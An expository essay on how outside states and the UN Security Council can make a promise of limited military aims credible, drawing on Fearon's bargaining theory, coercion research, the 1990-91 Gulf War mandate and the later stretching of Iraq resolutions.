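# Third-party guarantees that a use of force has limited aims

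## Why a promise to stop is hard to believe, and what an outsider can add

A third-party guarantee of limited aims is an arrangement in which an outside state, alliance or international body makes one government's promise to limit its use of force more believable to another. States often make such promises, for example that they will stop once they have bombed a weapons plant or pushed an invader back over a border. Their opponents have to decide whether to believe them, and governments have turned to the UN Security Council, allies, mediators and great powers for help in persuading the other side.

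Here, the striker is the state that uses or threatens force and promises to keep it limited, and the target is the state that must decide whether to believe that promise. Aims are limited when they stop short of conquest, regime change or lasting subordination. An assurance is the striker's promise to go no further if it reaches its stated goal or if the target holds back.

After the first strike, the target can hold back, assuming no more will follow, or fight back, assuming more will. If it retaliates against an attacker with limited aims, it may bring on a larger war that neither side had planned. If it waits while an attacker with unlimited aims destroys its air defences and missile launchers, it may have little left to fight with.

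Iran had to judge such a promise in June 2025, when the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites. American officials reportedly contacted Tehran that Saturday to say that they planned no further strikes and did not intend a wider war (The Jerusalem Post, *US warned Iran in advance of 'one-off' strikes*). In public, President Trump threatened to "go after other targets" if peace did not come quickly (The New Arab, *US reportedly assured Iran that strikes on nuclear sites were a 'one-off'*). On Sunday, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that Washington wanted regime change (AFP, *Pentagon says U.S. strikes 'devastated' Iran's nuclear program*, 2025). The threat was compatible with the assurance because it applied only if Iran did not make peace, but Tehran could not tell from these statements alone how far Washington meant to go.

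In January 2026 a senior Iranian official told reporters that Tehran would treat any attack, "limited, unlimited, surgical, kinetic, whatever they call it", as all-out war (Nichols, *Iran will treat any attack as all-out war against us*, 2026; Massoud, *Any new US strike on Iran means 'all-out war'*, 2026). A government that hopes to deter a strike has reason to say this even if it would hold back, so the remark is weak evidence of what Iran believed. Iran's later complaint to mediators is better evidence. Axios' *Iran suspects Trump's peace talk push is another trick* (2026) reports that Iranian officials told mediators in March 2026 that Trump had now tricked them twice. Both times, the attack came within days of a scheduled round of talks.

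### The information problem and the commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard account of why states fail to settle such disputes without fighting. Its premise is that war inflicts losses on both sides. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, the first would win a war with probability p, and their losses from fighting would be a and b respectively. War is then worth p − a to the first state and 1 − p − b to the second, so any settlement that gives the first state more than p − a and less than p + b leaves both better off than fighting. If p is 0.6 and a and b are both 0.1, any settlement that gives the first state between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. Fearon gives two main reasons why states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

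One reason a promise to stop is hard to believe is that the striker has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Fearon writes mostly about hidden strength and hidden willingness to fight, but hidden aims work in the same way. A striker that wants only to wreck a weapons plant will say so, but a striker that wants to bring down the government will make the same claim, because it may keep the target passive while the campaign gets under way. The target therefore cannot tell whether the striker's aims are limited now, which is the information problem. Talk alone does not solve it. In an appendix, Fearon analyzes a game in which one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing how costly the other would find a war. Letting the other state speak first at no cost changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as the first state does not choose its demand at random,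 because the other state would say whatever got it the best terms, however costly it would find a war.

The other answer is the commitment problem. Here the target may know the striker's motives perfectly and still have no reason to trust the promise, because the striker will gain by breaking it later. Fearon models this with a rising and a declining state. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and p₂, a higher number, from the next period on. It cannot bind itself to leave the extra leverage unused, so once it is stronger it will demand as much as the other side would barely accept in place of war. The declining state foresees this, and even if the rising state concedes everything today, it does better to fight now whenever

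δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is its cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next period relative to the present one. Put roughly, war comes when the expected loss of power is large compared with the cost of fighting. What moves the declining state, Fearon stresses, is less the fear of a later attack than the fear of the peace it would have to accept.

A limited strike can leave the target less able to resist later demands. If the bombs destroy its air defences or its best weapons, the striker can demand more next month than it could last month, even if it was sincere when it promised to stop. Fearon's example of a concession with the same effect is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad, and the Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press them for more. The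 Winter War followed, though both sides had clearly wished to avoid it.

A strike that achieves too little tempts the attacker to strike again. Davenport (2025) reported in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* that early intelligence assessments and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested the attacks of June 2025 might have set Iran's program back by only months. Even an attacker that cared only about the nuclear program, and had truthfully said so, would still have had a reason to attack again.

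The information and commitment problems often occur together, and Powell (2006) treats commitment problems both as a complement to informational accounts of war and as a possible primary cause of war. Evidence about the striker's intentions can ease the information problem but does little for the commitment problem, which eases only if someone changes what the striker stands to gain or lose. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. An effective sheriff could keep the peace between the gunslingers, but states have no equivalent authority above them.

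### The assurance dilemma

Research on coercion suggests that a strong state's promise to stop is harder to believe, even though the state has little to fear from a weak target and could safely stop. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) builds on a remark by the strategist Thomas Schelling that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies "And if you stop I won't". Power makes the threat more credible because a strong state risks less by shooting, but the same low risk makes the assurance less credible, since the state can easily come back with a second demand.

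A 2018 survey experiment tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read a scenario in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. The scenario randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more. On five-point scales, Chinese superiority raised the credibility of China's threat by about 0.40 points and lowered the credibility of its assurance by about 0.18. A record of keeping the Vietnam deal raised the assurance's credibility by about 0.34, did not change the threat's credibility, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

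Power still helped China on balance, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. That result may not carry over to a state already under attack. The median respondent thought China only as likely as not to follow through, so power could still make the threat much more credible. Once bombs have fallen, the threat is already much more credible, and additional strength may mostly make the striker's promise to stop harder to believe. Cebul and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their respondents were also ordinary citizens asked to imagine themselves as advisers in a dispute over distant islands, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their size.

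Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, uses the term "assurance dilemma" for this trade-off, in which the steps a state takes to make its threat credible undermine its promise not to punish a target that complies. The state's power is only one reason for the target to doubt that promise. The state may be using diplomacy as cover for an attack it has already decided on. It may have tied several demands to the same punishment, so that giving way on one brings no relief. It may have gathered a coalition in which some members want more than it does and can act on their own. Or it may learn something from the target's concessions that leads it to ask for more. The last two problems can undermine even an honest state's promise, because it cannot control its coalition or predict what it will later want. Cebul and colleagues quote the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz, who described the target's position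 when he told UN weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack "either if we implement or not implement".

Targets do sometimes concede despite the risk that the promise will be broken. Pauly counts 21 attempts to coerce states over their nuclear programs and finds that 15 of them, or 71%, won some concession, compared with around 35% for coercion in general. The count is generous, since it includes partial and temporary concessions, and a state that cannot reassure anyone will rarely reach a bargain it could break. The Vietnam result in the survey also suggests that the dilemma is less strict than Pauly's definition implies, because a record of restraint strengthened the assurance without weakening the threat. Backing from an outsider might do the same, raising the target's confidence while the striker's aircraft stay where they are.

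### Two tests for a third party's help

*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, treats credibility as a probability. The target weighs how likely it is to be punished even if it complies, and how much of that risk it can bear. Simple arithmetic, here with illustrative numbers, makes the idea usable.

Suppose a target that holds back loses 10 to a limited strike and 100 to an unlimited campaign. If it fights back, it loses 40 in either case. If the target believes the striker's aims are limited with probability q, it expects to lose 10q + 100(1 − q), or 100 − 90q, by holding back. It therefore holds back only if 100 − 90q is no more than 40, which requires q to be at least two thirds. We call this condition the belief test.

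A target that sees a 0.5 probability that the striker's aims are limited fails the test and fights. If a third party endorses the striker's claim, the effect on the target's belief depends on how often that party would also endorse a striker with unlimited aims. If it backs limited strikers 80% of the time and unlimited ones 30% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 0.73. If it still backs limited strikers 80% of the time but backs unlimited ones 60% of the time, the result is only 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or 0.57.

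| What the target hears | Belief that aims are limited | Expected cost of holding back | Cost of fighting back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from outside | 0.50 | 55 | 40 | Fights back |
| Endorsement from a selective third party (80% / 30%) | 0.73 | 35 | 40 | Holds back |
| Endorsement from a lenient third party (80% / 60%) | 0.57 | 49 | 40 | Fights back |
| Refusal by the selective third party | 0.22 | 80 | 40 | Fights back |

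An endorsement has value only because the third party might have refused it, which also makes a refusal damaging. A target that the striker has deceived before may start with a belief in the promise of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and a selective endorsement then raises it only to 0.53. On these numbers, such an endorsement cannot raise a belief that starts below about 0.43 far enough, which is one way to read the Iranian complaint that Axios reported.

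The fixed cost of 40 is a simplification. Retaliation may provoke a striker that would otherwise have stopped. If that raises the cost of fighting a limited striker to 60, the threshold for holding back falls from 0.67 to about 0.55. But a target that expects to lose its means of retaliation by waiting will want more certainty that the strike is limited before it holds back.

Under the breach test, a striker stops if its gain from going further is smaller than the penalty for doing so multiplied by the chance that someone imposes it. If the gain is 30 and the penalty is 50, the break-even chance is 60%. At 50%, the expected penalty is 25, so the striker goes on. At 70%, it is 35, so the striker stops. But if the first strike weakens the target so much that the gain from a second rises to 40, a 70% chance is no longer enough, and the guarantee works only if the chance of punishment is above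 80%. This is a simple example of the commitment problem, because the striker's promise to stop becomes less credible as its strikes succeed.

Cebul and colleagues point out that a striker's record of restraint helps with the information problem because it is evidence of modest aims, but it eases a commitment problem only if the striker values the record enough to fear losing it.

### Four roles for outsiders

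An authorizer is an international body, usually the UN Security Council, that passes a resolution (a mandate) permitting force for a stated purpose. It helps mainly with the belief test, because if its members would have refused an open-ended war, their consent is evidence that this one is narrower. It helps less with the breach test, because a striker that exceeds the mandate loses legal cover and goodwill but may lose nothing else.

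A partner with a veto can stop or narrow the operation by refusing consent, bases, airspace or forces. This can affect both tests, because a cautious partner's agreement to take part is evidence that the plan is limited, and its power to withdraw makes it harder for the leader to go further. The effect depends on the partner's own aims. In Pauly's account, coalition members with smaller demands than the leader's make an assurance more credible, while members with larger demands and the means to act alone spoil it.

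An intermediary carries messages between the parties and may add its own judgement of them. AP's *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal* (2026) describes the mediation that ended the Iran war in June 2026, in which Pakistan and Qatar, as the lead mediators, could do both. An intermediary can affect only the belief test, and only by the judgement it adds. If any striker would have sent the same message, whatever its aims, delivering it faithfully does not change what the target believes.

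A guarantor undertakes to penalize whoever breaks the promise. This changes the breach test, and so the target's beliefs, if the target knows of the undertaking and expects the guarantor to act. That expectation is hard to sustain when the guarantor depends on the striker. Pauly describes a small financial example from 2023, when Qatar took charge of $6 billion in Iranian oil revenue that the United States had agreed to unfreeze in return for five American detainees. After Iran released them, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it.

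*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds Fearon's two problems in the race to build superintelligent AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, would have rival states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The question is whether a third party could credibly guarantee that a state launching a delay strike, an attack meant to set an AI program back by months or years, would not go beyond delaying the program.

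## How UN authorization signals limited aims

Governments that want international approval for a use of force usually seek it from the UN Security Council. The Council has fifteen members, and a resolution passes if at least nine vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes it. A powerful state can usually fight without a resolution, and asking for one takes time and reduces its control. The political scientist Alexander Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) that such states still go to the Council because accepting constraints that a more ambitious state would refuse can show that their aims are limited.

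### Why a costly mandate is evidence of limited aims

When a powerful state uses force, other governments wonder how far it will go and whether they might be next. If they feel threatened, they can withhold help or make trouble for it on other issues, and a promise of restraint alone does little to prevent this. In 1998 the United States bombed a chemical plant in Sudan on its own authority, and a White House official later told Thompson that the strike had "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place".

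Thompson lists four burdens that a state accepts when it works through an international organization. It loses freedom of action because it has to present goals it can defend to the other members, which rules out the most aggressive ones from the start. It must bargain with governments that may want something in return for their votes. It has to wait while they deliberate. Finally, members with different interests continue to scrutinize its conduct after the vote. A state whose ambitions threatened others would be unwilling to accept these burdens, so accepting them is evidence of more modest aims.

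The argument works only if a striker with ambitious aims loses more by seeking a mandate than one with limited aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that international support is worth 20 to any striker, and that it loses 10 through bargaining, delay and scrutiny. A striker with limited aims gains 10 by going to the Council. A second striker also wants to install a new government in the target state, which it values at 25. A mandate would require it to give up that aim, so it would lose 35 to gain 20 and does better by acting alone. Other governments can then infer limited aims from the decision to seek a mandate.

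The inference fails if the ambitious striker expects to get around the mandate later. If it sees only a 30% chance that the limits will hold, it expects to lose 7.5 from them instead of 25. Its total expected loss falls to 17.5, less than the support is worth, so it goes to the Council too. In this example, the signal works only if the ambitious striker puts the chance that the limits will hold above 40%. Both strikers face bargaining and delay, which help tell them apart only if they weigh more heavily on the ambitious one. Otherwise, the signal depends on the ambitious striker expecting a lasting loss of freedom of action.

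An organization's approval is also more informative when its members are diverse. Thompson draws on research on committees in the US Congress, which found that legislators learn more from a diverse committee than from one full of enthusiasts, who would approve almost anything. The Council resembles the diverse committee because its ten elected seats go to different regions and any permanent member can block a resolution. In 1990 the elected members included Canada, Cuba, Ethiopia, Finland, Malaysia and Yemen.

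The members of a "coalition of the willing" join because they already agree with the leading state, so they impose few limits on it and would probably have backed a more ambitious plan. Their approval should therefore change the target's estimate of the leading state's aims very little. Thompson places regional organizations between these coalitions and the Security Council, because their members have a narrower range of interests than the Council's but do not all want the same thing.

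Diversity among the members is less useful when the state using force buys their votes. In Thompson's account, concessions to other members strengthen the signal because they add to the organization costs. But a government that votes yes in return for aid or a favour reveals little about whether it thinks the war will stay limited.

### Who receives the signal

In Thompson's account, the striker is signaling to states it is not attacking. He assumes that their leaders understand military affairs well but are unsure of the striker's intentions, and that the burdens a mandate places on the striker reassure them. Their publics know less and treat the Council's approval as a shortcut for judging whether the war serves a common purpose. Both effects make it easier for other governments to support the striker, regardless of what the target believes.

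Thompson also sets the commitment problem aside. In a footnote he writes that international organizations make it harder to back out of a course of action, but typically cannot solve this problem for powerful states. His example is the American decision to abandon the UN before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The target can also learn something about the striker's aims from UN authorization, because it sees the striker accept delays and give up options to get it. But the other Security Council members bargain mainly for their own interests. They have good reason to oppose an occupation that would make the striker dominant in the region, but much less reason to oppose the destruction of the target's army. A mandate is therefore better evidence against aims that would harm other states than against aims that would harm only the target. It reassures the target more if a friend with a veto votes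 for it, since that friend would lose by consenting to the target's destruction.

A mandate can also make the target hold back without reassuring it. Council approval may bring the striker bases, money and troops, which increase the target's losses if it fights back. If a mandate raises that loss from 40 to 50 in the earlier example, the target will hold back when it believes the probability of limited aims is at least about 0.56, rather than two thirds. A target that complies after a Council vote may therefore trust the striker no more than before. The same bases and troops make it easier for the striker to go further later.

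### Resolution 678 and the coalition against Iraq

The Gulf War of 1990–91 is Thompson's main case. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and many of the governments that wanted it to leave were also wary of the United States. King Fahd of Saudi Arabia suspected Washington of wanting permanent bases. The French defence minister warned of American "hegemonic temptations", and a Soviet official complained that there was no guarantee the Americans would leave Saudi Arabia after the crisis. Arab governments would not accept a war to overthrow Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein.

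The United States first gave up some freedom of action for Council support when it delayed enforcing the embargo. Resolution 661 banned trade with Iraq on 6 August, and American and British warships were ready to stop ships that broke the ban. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher wanted to stop them at once. Secretary of State James Baker persuaded President George H. W. Bush to wait, because acting alone would have lost Soviet support, and ships passed through for weeks. The Americans wanted a resolution that allowed the "minimum use of force", a phrase that could have covered almost anything. China, France and the Soviet Union held out for measures "commensurate to the specific circumstances as may be necessary", and the Council adopted that wording in Resolution 665 on 25 August.

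The same argument came up again in November, over an offensive to expel the Iraqi army. Thatcher warned Bush that they would "risk amendments" if they went back to the Council, and said she would rather go to war on their own terms. Baker spent much of the month winning votes with concessions and side-payments. The United States hoped for an early deadline for Iraq's withdrawal, the Soviet Union asked for 31 January, and the members settled on a French compromise of 15 January. Announcing a date gave Iraq time to dig in, and Bush worried in early January that the wait would lead to more deaths.

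The Council adopted Resolution 678 on 29 November, with Cuba and Yemen voting against and China abstaining. If Iraq had not complied by the deadline, the resolution authorized states cooperating with Kuwait "to use all necessary means" for two purposes. They could uphold Resolution 660, which demanded that Iraq withdraw, and the later resolutions on the crisis, and they could act "to restore international peace and security in the area". The demand for withdrawal would be met once Iraq left Kuwait, but restoring peace and security could justify much more. The resolution set no end date and did not say who would decide when peace had returned. Its text therefore limited the war less than the shared understanding behind it did. The Council later built on Resolution 678 in Resolution 687, which set the terms for Iraq after the war.

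The mandate helped Washington gather support. By November, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except the United Kingdom had made Council approval a condition of backing an offensive. Almost forty countries sent personnel, and foreign governments contributed $54 billion to the United States, most of it from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Germany. Thompson argues that these governments would not necessarily have helped without the mandate, because most of them had been deeply torn and had preferred more sanctions and diplomacy. This argument is persuasive because they stated their condition before the vote.

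It is harder to show that they gave their support because the mandate had reassured them about American aims. The day after the war began, Egypt's foreign minister said that its purpose was to liberate Kuwait and not to destroy Iraq, but he had joined the coalition and had to defend it to an Arab public. President François Mitterrand of France gave Baker a different reason for wanting a resolution, which was domestic consent. He thought that Article 51 of the UN Charter, on self-defence, was enough legally, but "fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers".

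There is even less evidence about Iraq, the target. Its representatives told the Council that the United States was trying to dominate the region, and its army stayed in Kuwait past the deadline. This does not prove that Saddam disbelieved the promise of a limited war. He could have believed it and still refused to leave, because the limited aim was to take Kuwait from him.

### Why the war stopped short of Baghdad

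The United States declared a ceasefire on 28 February 1991, with Kuwait free and Saddam still in power. The decision hurt Bush politically. Polls before the war had shown that many Americans wanted Saddam removed, and Bush's popularity fell sharply within months.

In *A World Transformed*, the memoir he wrote with his national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, Bush gives the mandate as a reason for stopping. In the passage Thompson quotes, he describes the mission as ending the aggression, driving Iraq's forces from Kuwait and restoring Kuwait's leaders. He writes that occupying Iraq would have gone "way beyond the imprimatur of international law bestowed by the resolutions". Colin Powell, then the most senior US military officer, and Bush's son George W. Bush both confirmed that the elder Bush had felt bound by the resolutions.

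The memoir appeared in 1998, after years of criticism that Bush had stopped too soon, and a legal limit was a dignified answer. Bush and Scowcroft also gave other reasons for stopping. They expected the Arab partners to desert the coalition if the Americans went on to occupy Iraq, and they feared that the United States would have to govern a hostile country with no clear way out. Thompson acknowledges that the cost of an occupation and the fear of a regional power vacuum played a part.

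The mandate, the partners and Washington's own interest all favoured the same decision, so it is unclear from this case whether the mandate alone would have been enough. Thompson's evidence about the administration's motives gives reason to doubt it. One official said that the administration's efforts at the UN "did not flow from lofty principles of international unity", and Scowcroft wrote that the UN could provide "a cloak of acceptability". A government that wanted the Council's approval mainly to make the war acceptable had less need of it once the war was won, unless it still wanted to keep its partners or avoid an occupation.

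The mandate may have had more influence in the autumn of 1990 than in February 1991. Early in the crisis, American options included invading Iraq and removing Saddam, and Washington had to drop them to get agreement in the Council. By the time Kuwait was free, the administration had spent months telling its partners that it would go no further. Most plausibly, the mandate set a stopping point that Bush already had good reasons to prefer and made it harder for him to go beyond it, though a president who badly wanted to take Baghdad might have tried anyway.

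### Voeten and Chapman on what approval does

*The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (Voeten 2005) presents the Council as an elite pact, an understanding among leading states about the limits of American power. In Voeten's view, governments and citizens usually want political reassurance about the consequences of a war rather than an independent judgement of whether it is right.

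Voeten starts from a coordination problem. A state that tries to punish the United States alone may lose trade and goodwill and achieve nothing. Many states acting together could make an unwelcome war much harder to wage, but each will join only if it expects the others to, and none wants to give up useful cooperation with Washington needlessly. They need a common sign that the United States has gone beyond a limit worth enforcing. A Security Council decision can provide one, because every government sees it and knows that the others have seen it too.

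Thompson's model treats the vote as evidence about the striker's aims, while Voeten's treats it as evidence about what other states will do. In Voeten's model, a target that sees the use of force approved should not expect other states to resist the striker on its behalf. His account also suggests how a mandate could help with the breach test. If governments treat the terms of a resolution as the agreed line, a striker that goes beyond them may lose cooperation from many states at once. The United States had considerable difficulty finding help with peacekeeping and reconstruction after it invaded Iraq without authorization in 2003, but that penalty did not deter the invasion.

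Both scholars doubt that the Council's influence comes mainly from moral authority. Thompson read 325 pages of speeches from four Council debates during the Gulf crisis and found only one approving use of "legitimate" or "legitimacy" to describe the Council or its resolutions. Speakers much more often described the Council as the voice of a varied international community. This gives some support to the scholars' view, but a diplomat who invokes the will of the international community may also be making a claim about legitimacy.

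Terrence Chapman's work concerns the public in the country using force. Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, start from a principal–agent model, in which voters have to judge a president who acts for them, knows more than they do, and wants to use force. The Council's approval gives voters some outside information. Across all militarized disputes between states from 1945 to 2001, Council support increased the rally behind the American president (the rise in approval that often accompanies a crisis) by as many as 9 percentage points, controlling for a range of other influences.

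A president can win public support without the Council's endorsement. Gershkoff and Kushner note that support for the 2003 Iraq war was high among both Republicans and Democrats, although the UN had not authorized it. This is compatible with Chapman and Reiter's result, because a president who already has high support can gain more from an endorsement.

Gallup recorded a rise in Bush's approval from 58% in early January 1991 to a peak of 89%. The UN vote itself cannot explain this rise, because the Council passed Resolution 678 five weeks before the poll that showed 58%, although Gallup lists the resolution among the steps that accompanied his gains.

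Thompson's comparison of European opinion has a similar weakness. About 70% of Western Europeans supported intervention in the first Gulf War, compared with 19% of Europeans in January 2003. But the earlier poll was taken in October 1990, before the Council had authorized an offensive and soon after Iraq had invaded a neighbour. The polls of early 2003 are better evidence because they asked about the same war with and without UN approval. In Gallup International's survey, the prospect of authorization raised favourable attitudes by 30 to 50% in most EU countries, 46% in Canada, 56% in Australia and 29% in India.

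These effects are large, but they are effects on support for a war, not on belief that it will stay limited. A president with more support at home and abroad can fight longer. UN approval may therefore strengthen the threat of force without making the promise to stop any more credible.

### How targets respond to international backing

Research on economic sanctions comes closer to measuring how the target itself reacts. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens studies when a sanctioned state retaliates with sanctions of its own. The data cover 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions that began between 1945 and 2005, and record whether an international organization supported them. A case counts as retaliation if the target imposed sanctions on the sender within 365 days. The main model allows for the possibility that weak states avoid imposing sanctions when they expect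 retaliation.

On average, an organization's support lowered the predicted chance of retaliation by about 3.8 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the relative size of the two economies:

| Sender's economy compared with the target's | Chance of retaliation without backing | Chance of retaliation with backing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times as large | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Less than a third as large | 12.2% | 1.7% |

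Organizations may choose to back sanctions that were unlikely to provoke retaliation anyway. Mertens tests for this in several ways, including by comparing the same pairs of states in years with and without sanctions. In the full version of that comparison, the general effect of backing was no longer statistically significant, but the extra protection for weak states that impose sanctions remained.

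Mertens's explanation is that a target that retaliates against a sender with international backing may face more senders, and its retaliation looks less justified. Both considerations discourage retaliation whatever the target thinks of the sender's intentions, so the explanation has little to do with limited aims. But Mertens also cites some evidence that intentions matter. Zarpli (2023) found that people in a sanctioned country are less willing to give way when they suspect the sender of ulterior motives. An organization that could allay that suspicion might make concessions easier, but the data on countersanctions cannot show whether any has done so.

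One of Mertens's examples of a very strong sender facing a weak target is the United States and Iraq, with the US economy about 100 times the size of Iraq's. Backing made almost no difference in such cases, partly because so few weak targets retaliated at all. A state under sanctions can also wait without losing its means of retaliation, while a state under air attack often cannot.

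## How authorized aims grow: Iraq after 1991 and Libya in 2011

In Iraq after 1991 and in Libya in 2011, states obtained the Security Council's authority for a narrow purpose and then used it for a wider one. The Council members who objected could not revoke that authority.

### How a mandate loses its limits

Governments that disagree about a war can often agree on a resolution if its wording leaves the disagreement unresolved. In *By passing the Security Council*, Lobel and Ratner (1999) point out that each side can later argue for the reading it prefers. They think the narrower reading should prevail unless the Council's members clearly meant otherwise, because the UN Charter favours peaceful settlement. The legal scholar Michael Byers is more sympathetic to deliberate ambiguity, which he sees as a way to preserve the rules for better times when they cannot resolve a crisis. Even if he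 is right about the rules, an ambiguous limit offers the target little protection, because the striker will be the first to interpret it.

The Council has no army, so it authorizes willing states to act, usually by "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". It used such wording for Kuwait in 1990 and over the next four years for Somalia, Bosnia, Rwanda and Haiti. The phrase sets no fixed limit on force. How much is necessary depends on the purpose, so a broader purpose allows a wider choice of targets. During the Gulf War, as Lobel and Ratner recount, some governments complained that the bombing seemed designed to destroy Iraq's industry and army. The United States and Britain answered that it served the purpose the Council had approved, driving Iraq out of Kuwait. Malaysia had voted for the authorization, but worried in January 1991 that the coalition was treating it as a "blank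 cheque".

Council members who think a striker has gone too far face another obstacle if the resolution has no end date. The authority lasts until the Council adopts a new resolution to end it, and a permanent member that is using force can veto that resolution. The legal scholar David Caron analyzed this problem, the "reverse veto", in 1993. Such a striker needs nine votes only once, perhaps in the week of a massacre, and can keep its authority even if all fourteen other members later withdraw their support.

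| Rule in the resolution | Result if the Council cannot agree | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | The authority continues | Any permanent member, including the striker |
| Fixed end date, renewable by vote | The authority ends | Any permanent member, including a friend of the target |
| No end date, but a majority can end it without a veto | The authority continues until a majority turns against it | No single member |

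A permanent member friendly to the target can protect it during a war only if that member will have another chance to use its veto, so its consent to an open-ended mandate is weaker reassurance than its consent to a three-month one. Because another permanent member can block the end of an open-ended mandate (the "reverse veto"), the mandate's limits are less likely to hold. Open-ended mandates therefore attract states with wider aims, which the Council's scrutiny should discourage.

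### The authority to attack Iraq after the ceasefire

The Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991, after the coalition had driven Iraq from Kuwait. The resolution required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law*, a US Justice Department opinion, quotes the accompanying demand for "urgent, on-site inspection". A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear program.

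Governments disagreed about whether the wartime authority to use force in Resolution 678 had survived the ceasefire. Lobel and Ratner argue that it had not, and their best evidence is the proposals the Council refused to adopt. During negotiations over a provisional ceasefire in March 1991, the United States proposed to affirm the coalition's right to "resume offensive combat operations" if Iraq disobeyed. Other members objected, and the Council referred only to the existing authority. The Council also rejected the first American draft of Resolution 687, which would have let coalition states guarantee the Kuwaiti border by "all necessary means". India's representative said the sponsors had explained that the Council itself would meet to respond to any violation of the border. Russia agreed, and no sponsor contradicted them. The formal ceasefire took effect when Iraq accepted the terms, before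 it had carried them out.

American officials took the opposite view within months, and President Bush threatened force under the old authority in 1991. A later opinion from the U.S. Department of Justice described the ceasefire as having suspended hostilities and claimed "continuing authority to use force against Iraq". On this view, a serious Iraqi violation could end the ceasefire and revive the permission to fight. The Council gave this position some support in January 1993, when its president declared Iraq in "material breach" of Resolution 687. Western aircraft then attacked. But when the United States and Britain sought the same finding several times between 1996 and 1998, the Council refused, aware that they would use it to justify force.

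Early in 1998, during a dispute over access for inspectors, the United States threatened Iraq with a "significant" military campaign. Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated an agreement in Baghdad, which the Council unanimously endorsed in Resolution 1154. Russia stressed that the members had excluded any "hint of automaticity" in the use of force. That December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq without a new authorization, and in March 2003 they invaded. Kirgis's *Armed Force in Iraq* (2003) includes an addendum by Mary Ellen O'Connell on the letters that the two governments sent to the Council. The United States argued that the basis for the ceasefire no longer existed and that the earlier authority to use force had revived. Britain claimed a right to enforce the disarmament resolutions.

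The drafting history favours Lobel and Ratner, but winning the legal argument could not have stopped the war. Only the Council could have settled the matter, and the United States or Britain could have vetoed any resolution declaring that the authority had ended. As a result, the permission to free Kuwait was used twelve years later to argue for occupying Iraq.

### Sanctions that disarmament would not end

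Paragraph 22 of Resolution 687 also assured Iraq that the UN ban on its exports would end once the Council agreed that it had met the resolution's disarmament requirements. This assurance contained a reverse veto, since the United States or Britain could withhold agreement indefinitely. The ban put severe pressure on Iraq because it needed oil revenue to pay for imports, which, as Pauly notes, had supplied 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the invasion of Kuwait.

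American officials undermined the assurance almost from the start. In May 1991 Bush said that he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein held power. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations, and in October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official US policy. France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions gradually in return for partial compliance, but the United States and Britain blocked them. Even a more willing administration would have struggled to make a convincing promise. Lee Feinstein, a State Department official, told Pauly that a hostile Congress "would have leapt down our throats" if the administration had drastically loosened the sanctions.

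In August 1991, according to recordings that became available after the 2003 invasion, Saddam complained to advisers that he had given up his missiles and his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and received "not even a piece of bread." This was only partly true. He had first ordered scientists to resume work on uranium enrichment, then changed course and had most of the undeclared weapons and equipment secretly destroyed. But his officials were still hiding how far the programs had gone, and they destroyed records that could later have proved the weapons no longer existed. Pauly attributes much of the concealment to fear that each new admission would bring more punishment and embarrass the governments that defended Iraq in the Council.

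For several years, Saddam still thought that compliance might get the sanctions lifted. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, and the CIA later concluded that Baghdad had hoped this would end the sanctions immediately. In 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to pressure the Council, then backed down. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995 and began talking to inspectors. Iraq expected him to reveal everything, so it handed over large quantities of documents about work it had hidden.

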